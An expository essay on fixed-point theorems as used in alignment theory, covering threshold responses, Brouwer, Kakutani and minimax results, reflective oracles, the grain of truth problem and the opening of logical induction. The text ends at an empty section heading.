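# What alignment theory loses when continuity assumptions fail

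## Fixed points, continuity and thresholds

Alignment theory studies, mostly with mathematics and philosophy, how to build AI agents that reliably do what their designers intend. Much of it concerns beliefs and plans that change what they are about, as when two agents each try to predict the other, or a published forecast alters the behaviour it predicts. The standard way to show that such a loop has a consistent answer is to find a fixed point. The response map f takes a belief, forecast, model or policy to what the world or other agents do in reply, or to the best revision given that reply. A fixed point is an x with f(x) = x, such as a forecast that is still right after everyone has reacted to it.

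Proofs that a fixed point exists usually assume that f is continuous, meaning that f(x) stays as close as one likes to f(x₀) if x stays close enough to x₀. Many responses are not continuous. A doctor who treats every patient above a risk cutoff follows a threshold rule, which switches from one output to another when a number crosses a set value. A program that prints a single bit has a discrete output, with no values between the two it can print.

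Proofs also use continuity for different purposes. It can ensure that a fixed point exists, or that there is a best choice when otherwise every choice might have a better one. It can also make a process converge, or keep small errors from invalidating an answer. A discontinuity may undermine one of these results and leave the others intact, so it helps to know which one a given proof needs.

### A response that no forecast matches

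Let forecasts be numbers between 0 and 1, and let

f(x) = 1 if x ≤ 1/2, and f(x) = 0 if x > 1/2.

For example, x could be a student's predicted chance of graduating. The school helps every student whose forecast is 1/2 or lower, the help always works, and nobody graduates without it. Then no forecast is right, because any x up to 1/2 makes the actual chance 1, and any higher x makes it 0.

The map comes from the 2020 work by Perdomo and colleagues that founded the study of predictions that influence their own outcomes. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show that with this map, if a developer keeps refitting the model to the latest data, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

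The map from the school example, with a different cutoff, also appears in an argument about free will. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested that if physics determines his actions, someone should be able to tell him what he will do, yet he could simply do the opposite. The forum post *Fixed points and free will* replaces the definite prediction with an announced probability and describes an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, that tries to prove the announcement wrong. If the announcement gives either action 75% or more, the agent takes the other one. If both get more than 25%, it takes action 0. So if x is the announced probability of action 1, the agent takes action 1 when x ≤ 1/4 and action 0 otherwise.

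### Brouwer's theorem and smoothing

L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1911 that continuity rules this out, given the right kind of space:

If X is a non-empty, compact, convex subset of ℝⁿ and f: X → X is continuous, then f(x\*) = x\* for some x\* in X.

Compact here means closed and bounded, and convex means that X contains the line segment between any two of its points. The proof on [0,1] uses the difference f(x) − x, which is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. If the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 somewhere. In the threshold example, it falls to +1/2 at the cutoff and then jumps to just below −1/2, so it never equals 0.

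Continuity alone does not guarantee a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem also requires the set to be compact and convex. The map x + 1 on the real line is continuous but moves every point, which is possible because the line is unbounded. The map x/2 on the interval (0, 1] has no fixed point either, because the only candidate, 0, is missing. The set {0, 1} is compact but not convex. Swapping its two points is continuous, as is every function on a finite set, but leaves no point fixed. Brouwer's theorem therefore does not apply to a deterministic agent with two possible outputs, because its set of outputs is not convex, and assuming that its response is continuous does not guarantee a fixed point.

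A commenter on *Fixed points and free will* argued that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to a digital agent, because such an agent reads a probability as a string of digits, and the space of such strings breaks up into separate pieces. The author replied that physical devices are not perfectly digital, and that a continuous response with a little added noise still comes close to a fixed point with high probability.

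The first repair, smoothing, replaces the jump with a steep ramp. Let the response be 1 up to x = 0.45, 0 from x = 0.55 onward, and (0.55 − x)/0.1 in between. This map is continuous, and its only fixed point is x = 1/2, where it returns 0.05/0.1 = 1/2.

Whether the repair is legitimate depends on where the ramp comes from. If the school really does help a gradually shrinking share of students as forecasts rise, then 1/2 is a correct forecast. But the same ramp also appears when the school keeps its sharp cutoff and someone blurs the forecast, because (0.55 − x)/0.1 is exactly the share of the window from x − 0.05 to x + 0.05 that lies at or below 1/2. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ_p-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) uses this kind of blurring in any number of dimensions. It averages a discontinuous f over a ball of radius δ around each point. The averaged map is continuous,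 so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x\*. If y is drawn at random from the ball around x\*, the average of y − f(y) is zero, up to an error proportional to δ. The average of y therefore approximately matches the average response, but this does not give a fixed point of f itself.

### Free choice at ties and Kakutani's theorem

The second repair keeps the jump and changes the rule only at x = 1/2. Let F(x), the set of permitted responses to a forecast x, be {1} for x < 1/2, {0} for x > 1/2, and the whole interval [0,1] for x = 1/2. The forecast x = 1/2 is now consistent because F(1/2) contains 1/2.

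Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1941 covers maps of this kind:

If X is a non-empty, compact, convex subset of ℝⁿ, each F(x) is a non-empty convex subset of X, and F has a closed graph, then x\* ∈ F(x\*) for some x\* in X.

A closed graph means that limits of permitted pairs are permitted: if xₙ → x, yₙ → y and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x). The threshold example shows why the theorem needs both conditions on F. The original f fails the closed-graph condition because forecasts just above 1/2 produce the response 0, but 1/2 itself does not. If both 0 and 1 are permitted at the cutoff, the graph is closed, but {0, 1} is not convex and there is still no fixed point. Convexity requires permitting every value between 0 and 1 there too, which makes 1/2 a fixed point.

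Kakutani's theorem can be proved from Brouwer's by approximating a set-valued map F with continuous maps that replace its jumps with steeper and steeper ramps. Each continuous map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and because F has a closed graph, a limit of these points is a fixed point of F.

The freedom at the tie is limited. With the cutoff at 1/4, the only consistent forecast is 1/4, and it is consistent only if the agent at the tie takes action 1 with probability exactly 1/4. An agent with a fixed tie-breaking rule, even a random one such as flipping a fair coin, will generally not act with that probability. The tie-breaking probability has to be set to match the fixed point. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that may consult the same oracle, allow this by construction.

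### Mixing and the minimax theorem

The third repair, mixing, draws the forecast at random and evaluates the average result, leaving the response map unchanged. Much depends on how the result is evaluated.

The lenient test requires only that the average forecast equal the average response. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the forecast is 0 or 1, and the response is 1 to a forecast of 0 and 0 to a forecast of 1. Both averages are 1/2, so the test is passed, even though each forecast misses its response by 1, the largest possible error. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, call a distribution with this property an expected fixed point. The same coin flip also passes for the continuous map 3/4 − x/2, whose only true fixed point is 1/2, because the responses are 3/4 and 1/4, which average 1/2.

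A stricter test measures each forecast's squared error, (f(x) − x)², and checks whether some fixed number c would have done better against the same responses. The coin flip between 0 and 1 fails badly, because its squared error is always 1, while that of c = 1/2 would have been 1/4. A coin flip between 0.50 and 0.51 does much better. The responses are 1 and 0, so the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.2601. Their average is 0.25505, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed number. This gap of about 0.005 shrinks toward zero as the upper forecast moves down toward the cutoff, even though each forecast is still off by about a half.

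That such a mixture exists, for this map or a far wilder one, follows from the minimax theorem. John von Neumann proved the original in 1928 for finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss: if both players may randomize, it makes no difference who commits to a strategy first. Maurice Sion generalized it in 1958. In a slightly simplified form:

Suppose M is convex, C is compact and convex, and Φ(μ, c) is convex and lower semicontinuous in μ ∈ M, and concave and upper semicontinuous in c ∈ C. Then inf over μ of max over c of Φ(μ, c) = max over c of inf over μ of Φ(μ, c).

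(Semicontinuity, a one-sided kind of continuity, gets its definition below. "Inf" is the greatest lower bound, which a function may approach without reaching.)

To use the equation, let μ be a distribution over forecasts with finitely many possible values, and let Φ(μ, c) be the average of (f(x) − x)² − (f(x) − c)² when x is drawn from μ. This is how much lower the average squared error is for the fixed number c than for the mixture μ. If c is chosen first, we can choose the μ that puts all its weight on c, which makes the difference zero. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore at most 0, and so is the left-hand side. So for any ε > 0, there is a mixture μ with Φ(μ, c) ≤ ε for every c.

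The jump in f doesn't affect this argument, because Φ is an average over μ, and an average is linear in its weights whatever values it averages. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, prove the general statement this way for any response and call the result a performatively stable mixture.

Farina and Perdomo's proof needs the loss to be continuous and convex in the fixed alternative. As an example of what can go wrong, suppose one player picks x to maximize the cost (x − y)² on the unit square, and the other picks y to minimize it. If y is chosen second, the cost is 0, but if y is chosen first, the best choice is 1/2 and the cost is 1/4. The order matters because the cost is convex in x, while the minimax theorem requires it to be concave. Farina and Perdomo use the same pattern to construct a continuous but non-convex loss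 for which every mixture loses to some fixed model by at least 1/4, so randomizing does not solve the problem even approximately.

### When a best choice exists

In the school example, the forecast x = 1/2 has the lowest possible squared error, 1/4, but it is not a fixed point. The best forecast therefore need not be self-consistent, and when there is a jump, a best forecast or a self-consistent one may not exist.

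With the cutoff back at 1/4, forecasts up to and including 1/4 bring the response 1 and have squared error (1 − x)², which is at least 9/16. Forecasts above 1/4 bring the response 0 and have squared error x². As x falls toward 1/4, the error approaches 1/16, but at 1/4 it jumps to 9/16, so there is no best forecast. If x = 1/4 brings the response 0 instead, the error there is 1/16 and 1/4 is the best forecast. There is still no fixed point, and the response to this best forecast is 0.

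A function h is lower semicontinuous at x₀ if, for every ε > 0, h(x) > h(x₀) − ε at all points x close enough to x₀. It is upper semicontinuous if h(x) < h(x₀) + ε instead, and continuous if both hold. On a nonempty compact set, every lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum and every upper semicontinuous function attains its maximum, so an optimum can exist even when the objective jumps, provided the jumps go in the right direction.

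Without continuity, mixing can get as close to a solution as desired, but an exact solution may not exist. Farina and Perdomo give an example on [−1, 1] in which the response is the sign of the model θ (with the sign of 0 set to 1). The gap, meaning the amount by which the best fixed alternative beats a mixture, is the average of |θ| plus the absolute value of the average sign. An even mix of −a and a has a gap of a, for any a > 0 in the interval. To reach zero, the mixture would have to put all its weight on θ = 0, but then the average sign is 1. In *Expected Variational Inequalities*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) had already found that, in a broader class of problems that includes fixed points, solutions on average exist to any desired precision without continuity, while exact ones may not exist. A gap of one in a million makes no practical difference, but it matters in proofs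 that go on to treat the solution as exact.

### Convergence and robustness

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y, so the output moves at most L times as far as the input. This condition is stronger than continuity. The square root is continuous on [0,1] but has no such constant, because its slope grows without bound near 0. If L is below 1, the function is a contraction.

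Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction of a closed subset of ℝⁿ into itself has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. Each step multiplies the error by at most the contraction constant L. The set need not be bounded or convex. For the map 3/4 − x/2, where L is 1/2, the sequence starting at x = 1 continues 1/4, 5/8, 7/16 and converges to 1/2.

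Continuity alone does not guarantee this. The map 1 − x has L = 1 and a fixed point at 1/2, but iterating it from 0 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. The ramp used for smoothing has L = 10. Starting from 0.51, close to its fixed point, it goes to 0.4 and then alternates between 1 and 0, as the jump it replaced did. So smoothing can restore the existence of a fixed point without making the iteration converge to it.

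Contraction also limits how far an approximate fixed point can be from the true one. If x differs from its response by at most ε, then x lies within ε/(1 − L) of the fixed point. This bound weakens quickly as L approaches 1. Under the map 0.99x, for example, the point x = 1 differs from its response by only 0.01 but is a full unit from the fixed point at 0.

Anagnostides and colleagues extend the bound to random answers using fixed sets, a stricter notion than expected fixed points. A fixed set is a finite set of points, each a weighted average of the responses to points in the set. For a contraction, the distribution associated with an exact fixed set puts all its weight on the one true fixed point, so randomization adds nothing. For Lipschitz maps in general, they show that finding an approximate fixed set of moderate size is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as computing an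 approximate Brouwer fixed point or a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for either problem. Expected fixed points, by contrast, can be computed efficiently.

A probability distribution P is absolutely continuous with respect to another, Q, when every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. This condition limits which events P can make possible and, despite its name, is unrelated to jumps in a response. It matters for quantilizers, which are agents that sample their actions from the better part of a trusted distribution.

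## Reflective oracles

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each could correctly predict the other, no outcome would be consistent. If the first program plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first predicts tails and plays tails. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

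*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with the problem of programs trying to predict their opponents. If two programs each run the other's code, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether an ordinary program ever stops, would let a player predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent that also uses the oracle.

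Game theory avoids the contradiction by using mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. If both players choose heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy unless the other also changes, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the theory starts from a list of players and treats them differently from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that reason about an opponent as they would about any other part of their environment.

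### The definition

Their machines are programs that can flip coins and call an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The query asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself call O, even about M. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

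- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or randomize between them with any probabilities. Each call uses fresh randomness, even when a machine repeats a query. The probability of answering 1 on each query therefore describes the oracle completely.

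A program with a reflective oracle can use binary search to find any machine's output probability to any desired precision. It first checks whether the probability is above or below 1/2, then compares it with 1/4 or 3/4, and continues halving the interval. It cannot confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2, because in that case the oracle may give either answer when queried about 1/2.

### Machines that ask about themselves

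Let L be the machine that queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer, so that L = 1 − O(L, 1/2). (Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to use its own source code.) This is a version of the liar paradox. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If a < 1/2, then L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. That would make a equal to 1.
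- If a > 1/2, then L outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, and the oracle must answer 0 with certainty. That would make a equal to 0.
- If a = 1/2, then L outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer as it likes, including 1 half the time.

Only a = 1/2 is consistent. If L queries the oracle about 1/4 instead, L must output 1 with probability exactly 1/4, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 3/4. The agent that tried to falsify an announced probability needed a tie-breaking probability that matched its cutoff, and here the oracle supplies it.

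Now let C be the machine that outputs the oracle's answer unchanged, so that C = O(C, 1/2), and let a be the probability that C outputs 1. If a = 1, the answer 1 is correct, and if a = 0, the answer 0 is correct. If a = 1/2, the query is at a tie and any answer is allowed. So a has three consistent values, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

A natural search may not find the oracle that makes the world easiest to predict, even though preferring that oracle is an obvious way to choose. Suppose a machine G queries O(G, 0.3), outputs 0 if the answer is 0, and outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the answer is 1. The consistent values are again a = 0, a = 1/3 and a = 1. G's output is certain at a = 0. If a search starts from a = 1/2 and repeatedly moves a a little toward the correct answer, G initially outputs 1 with probability 0.45. This is above 0.3, so the search raises a until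 it reaches 1, where G's output is uncertain. Anyone who uses reflective oracles to model predictors therefore needs a further rule for selecting an oracle, and the predictions can depend on that rule.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Each machine above is easy to solve on its own, but a reflective oracle has to answer all queries consistently, including those about machines that query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by finding a fixed point of a map on pairs of functions. The first function, query(M, p), is the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second, eval(M), is a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1.

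A pair of such functions is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The set of all these lists is convex. It is also compact, if convergence of a sequence of lists means that each entry converges separately. The map F takes a pair (query, eval) to the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that satisfy two rules:

1. query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, and 0 if eval(M) < p. If eval(M) = p, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
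2. eval′(M) agrees with one step of M's computation. If M halts with output 0 or 1, eval′(M) is that output. If M takes a deterministic step and continues as N, eval′(M) = eval(N). If M flips a coin, eval′(M) is the weighted average over the two continuations. If M calls the oracle and gets the answer 1 with probability q, continuing as N₁ after a 1 and as N₀ after a 0, then eval′(M) = q·eval(N₁) + (1 − q)·eval(N₀).

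The set F(query, eval) is never empty, and it is convex because the rules either fix an entry or allow the whole interval. F also has a closed graph, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of permitted pairs is itself permitted. The second rule still holds in the limit because its formulas are continuous. For the first rule, if eval(M) > p in the limit, then eval(M) > p from some point in the sequence onward, so query′(M, p) is 1 from there on and in the limit. The case eval(M) < p works the same way. If eval(M) = p in the limit, query′(M, p) may converge to any value, which the rule allows but a fixed tie-breaking rule would not.

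Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces gives a pair (query, eval) that belongs to its own set F(query, eval). By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1, both bounds converge to the probability that M outputs 1 as T grows, so eval(M) equals that probability. The first rule then becomes the two reflection conditions.

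The proof follows machines one step at a time because a machine's overall output probability can jump even though each step is continuous. Let R be a machine that repeats some fixed query until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. If the answer is 1 with any positive probability q, R outputs 1 with certainty, but if q = 0, R runs forever. At a fixed point, the second rule requires eval(R) = q + (1 − q)·eval(R), which forces eval(R) = 1 when q > 0 and allows any value when q = 0. The proof therefore also allows a free choice about machines that may never halt. An extended definition covers such machines and lets the oracle assign the probability that they never halt to 0 or 1.

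### An agent that chooses with one query

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by the consequences it causes. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities between 0 and 1. Let d be the expected utility of action 1 minus that of action 0. The function that picks the best action (the argmax) returns 1 if d > 0 and 0 if d < 0, so it jumps at d = 0. If d depends on other agents who predict this one, the jump can leave the agents with no consistent set of deterministic choices, as in Matching Pennies.

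Fallenstein and colleagues turn the comparison into a query. They define a machine E that simulates the outcome of each action and outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1)/2.

Averaged over the simulation's randomness, E outputs 1 with probability (1 + d)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries O(E, 1/2) and takes the action that matches the answer. In their example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these have utilities 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If both actions had equal expected utility, the oracle could give either answer, and either action would be optimal. The oracle's freedom at ties therefore accommodates the jump from one action to the other without lowering the agent's expected utility. With more than two actions, the agent compares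 each new action with the best so far.

If d is exactly 0, estimating it more and more precisely never settles which action to take, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The agent needs the oracle to break the tie.

The oracle makes a consistent choice possible, but it does not make the choice continuous in the agent's beliefs. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, studies an agent that plans only one step ahead and uses a reflective oracle to predict both its environment and its own future actions. The argmax makes its policy discontinuous in its beliefs. Wyeth hoped to show that the agent would still act almost optimally if its beliefs were close enough to the truth, but later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not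 take. In a related example, the agent is on an island and could easily swim to a better one. If it is unsure whether it will swim after jumping in, it may stay where it is and never learn that it would have swum.

### From best responses to Nash equilibrium

Suppose several agents of this kind share a world and an oracle. For each agent i, let Eᵢ be the machine that compares the agent's two actions. Eᵢ simulates each action's consequences by running the other agents' programs, which make their own oracle calls. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2).

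The proof shows that Nash equilibrium and reflection place the same requirements on each agent, so each condition implies the other. In a Nash equilibrium, an agent gives positive probability only to actions that maximize its expected utility, given what the others do. If action 1 is better for agent i, equilibrium therefore requires sᵢ = 1. Reflection also requires sᵢ = 1, because Eᵢ then outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If action 0 is better, both conditions require sᵢ = 0. If the actions are equally good, both allow any sᵢ.

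In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let winning have utility 1 and losing 0. The first player's expected utility is s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability s₂. The second player wants to mismatch, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₁ were above 1/2, reflection would force s₂ = 0, which would force s₁ = 0. If s₁ were below 1/2, reflection would force s₂ = 1, which would force s₁ = 1. So s₁ must be 1/2, which requires the first player to be indifferent between heads and tails, and therefore s₂ = 1/2. The players randomize without intending to, because the oracle's random answers determine their actions.

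Every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle, so choosing an oracle also means choosing an equilibrium. If both players want to match, E₁ outputs 1 with probability s₂ and E₂ with probability s₁. The consistent pairs are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1), just as the machine C had three consistent answers. If the players used different oracles, one might play 0 because its oracle predicts 0 from both, while the other plays 1 because its oracle predicts 1 from both. Both players would then lose, even though both oracles are reflective. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for separate players in the real world. They consider it more plausible for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

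### The grain of truth problem

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, but real players usually have to learn what those strategies are. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, start with a prior over the other players' strategies, and update it by Bayes' rule. They proved that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", roughly meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

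Such priors are hard to find, because the players need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects in every round. The class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about this class is in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, makes this false. The class of all computable strategies doesn't work either, because a player generally needs more computing power than the strategies it is modelling.

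Leike and colleagues solve this by allowing every strategy and environment that a probabilistic machine can compute with a given reflective oracle. Some of these machines never halt on some inputs, so the oracle assigns the missing probability to give each machine a proper probability distribution. They then average all the distributions with positive weights. A machine with the oracle can compute a completed version of this average, so the Bayesian mixture belongs to the class it averages over. A machine with the oracle can also compute a best response to the mixture, because this only requires comparing two actions, which takes one more oracle query. Each agent therefore considers environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind among its possibilities.

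Leike and colleagues said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to known repeated games, but did not prove that its conditions hold. They also said that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the conditions hold and show that the players don't need this knowledge. They construct a strategy in the class that gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the class gives it, where the fraction can depend on the other strategy but not on the history. If each player uses this strategy as its belief about each opponent and plays a best response, then with probability 1 play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies with players who care little about the future, this means that each plays heads about half the time.

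If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth does not ensure that they learn to play best responses. Leike and colleagues give an example in Matching Pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and wins only every third round. The second player would do better by playing the opposite of the pattern. But each player's prior leaves it nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Leike and colleagues propose Thompson sampling, in which a player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. With this method, the probability that each player is playing an approximate best response tends to 1.

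### Nachbar's theorem

These results might seem to contradict a theorem that John Nachbar proved in 1997 and extended in 2005. It applies to repeated games like Matching Pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and the payoff a player can guarantee with a definite action is lower than the payoff opponents can hold that player to. As Wyeth and colleagues describe the result, no class of policies for such a game can satisfy all four of these conditions:

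- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the others.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class still contains a policy after simple changes to it, such as renaming the actions.
- **Purity:** there is an ε > 0 such that, for every randomized policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the randomized one gives probability above ε.
- **Consistency:** each player always has an approximate best response in the class.

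The class built with a reflective oracle violates purity. Let T₁, T₂, and so on be a list of all the machines, and let π be the policy that in round t asks the oracle whether Tₜ is more likely to play 1 than 0 on the current history, then plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If Tₜ is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so in round t Tₜ takes an action that π gives probability zero. This holds for every deterministic policy in the class, because each one appears somewhere in the list.

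π is also in the list, so in the round when its own number comes up, it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite. It is then the liar machine, and the oracle makes it randomize evenly. A deterministic policy would have to disagree with itself in that round, so a class of deterministic policies could not contain π.

This also explains how Bayesian players can end up randomizing. A Bayesian always has a deterministic best response, but Leike and colleagues note that such policies are typically not computable with the oracle. The best responses that are computable with it let the oracle break exact ties, which it can do at random.

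The result then depends on whether exact ties occur. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if one adds a small random real number to each payoff in a game such as Matching Pennies, rational players fail with probability 1 to learn to predict each other. The perturbed payoffs almost never make two actions exactly equal in value, so the players do not randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real payoffs. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs, because it fills in the missing probabilities of machines that may not halt, and so it can make the two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection for computable payoffs, but it requires the oracle to fit the game to infinite precision.

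### Limit computability

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues construct one that is limit computable, meaning that for each answer probability, a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the correct value. The program's output may never show how close the current guess is.

Their construction is a program that works through a list of all queries. At stage k, the program assigns each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the machines in these queries for k steps and checks whether the reflection conditions already fail. If they don't, the program adds a query and refines the earlier answers slightly. If no refinement works, it backtracks. Because a reflective oracle exists, rounding its answers gives an endless series of refinements that passes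 every check, so the search cannot run out of options. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program backtracks to it only finitely often. The answers therefore converge, and the limit is a reflective oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction from two possible outputs to any finite number and allow players to have different sets of actions. The strategies in the convergence results can use such an oracle, so they are limit computable too.

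### Deterministic, approximate or dependent answers

A deterministic oracle cannot answer the liar machine's query. If agents use one to play games, the only equilibria left are those in which nobody randomizes. Players who both want to match can still both play 0 or both play 1, but Matching Pennies has no such equilibrium.

Universal prediction suffers as well. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by averaging over all programs that might generate it, with more weight on shorter programs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that with any deterministic oracle, the optimal predictor for the corresponding class needs more computing power than the oracle provides. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor but also enlarges the class, so the problem returns. With a reflective oracle, the optimal predictor belongs to the class it predicts.

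Kusum uses this to prove that the predictor learns partial rules. For example, every even bit of a sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition if the odd bits depend on its own forecasts in certain ways, but the reflective predictor always learns it. This is because combining the reflective predictor's forecasts for the odd bits with the repetition rule for the even bits gives another predictor in the same class, and the reflective predictor can do worse than that one by only a bounded total amount.

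Reflective oracles change what machines can compute, but ordinary randomization, such as flipping coins, does not make exact universal prediction possible. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) makes this point about predicting a market's next move.

Approximate answers weaken the equilibrium result less. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with a probability that increases continuously from 0 to 1 as M's output probability increases from p − δ to p + δ. The existence proof still works with this smoothing. An agent sometimes takes the worse action, but only when E's output probability is within δ of 1/2, so the difference in utility is less than 2δ. The agents therefore play an approximate Nash equilibrium in which none can gain 2δ or more by switching.

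No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. If one could, a machine D could run it on the query (D, 1/2), then output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D is deterministic, so the true answer probability is 1 if D outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 0. An error of at most 1/3 leaves the result on the correct side of 1/2, so D would output 0 when the true probability is 1 and 1 when it is 0, which is a contradiction. Leike and colleagues use the same kind of argument to show that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. The limit-computable construction avoids the contradiction only because it provides no error bound at any finite stage.

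The oracle's answer probabilities determine what machines do only if calls to the oracle are independent. If a machine asks the same query twice and outputs 1 when the answers differ, it outputs 1 with probability 2a(1 − a) if the calls are independent, but never if the oracle repeats its first answer. For certain finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues also present a more elementary existence proof that constructs a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. They have to add players that copy each answer probability so that a machine can make several independent calls. A variant of Matching Pennies forces each copy to use the same probability as the original.

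The equilibrium result fails too. In Matching Pennies, suppose the oracle answers both players' queries with the same coin flip. Each player still chooses heads with probability 1/2, and both reflection conditions hold. But the choices always match, so the first player wins every time.

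## Logical induction

Reflective oracles are uncomputable, but a program can compute probabilities that handle self-reference in a similar way and improve over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't computed it can reasonably assign the claim a probability of 10%.

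### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The probability of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share that day. A slow theorem prover, which they call the deductive process, outputs a growing list of proved sentences.

A trader is a sequence of daily strategies, each of which turns the prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy and sell. On day n, the trader's holdings have one value for each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by Boolean logic alone, with what the prover has published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means it can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount.

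Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader may seem to lose 50 cents a day until the proof appears, but then its net worth rises by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. If the prover publishes "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are together worth at least $10.

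The logical induction criterion is the following condition on a market:

No efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to the deductive process.

Efficiently computable means that a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process. A logical inductor's prices converge, and the limits form a consistent probability distribution. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even when the proof of φₙ appears long after day n.

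### Trades that depend continuously on prices

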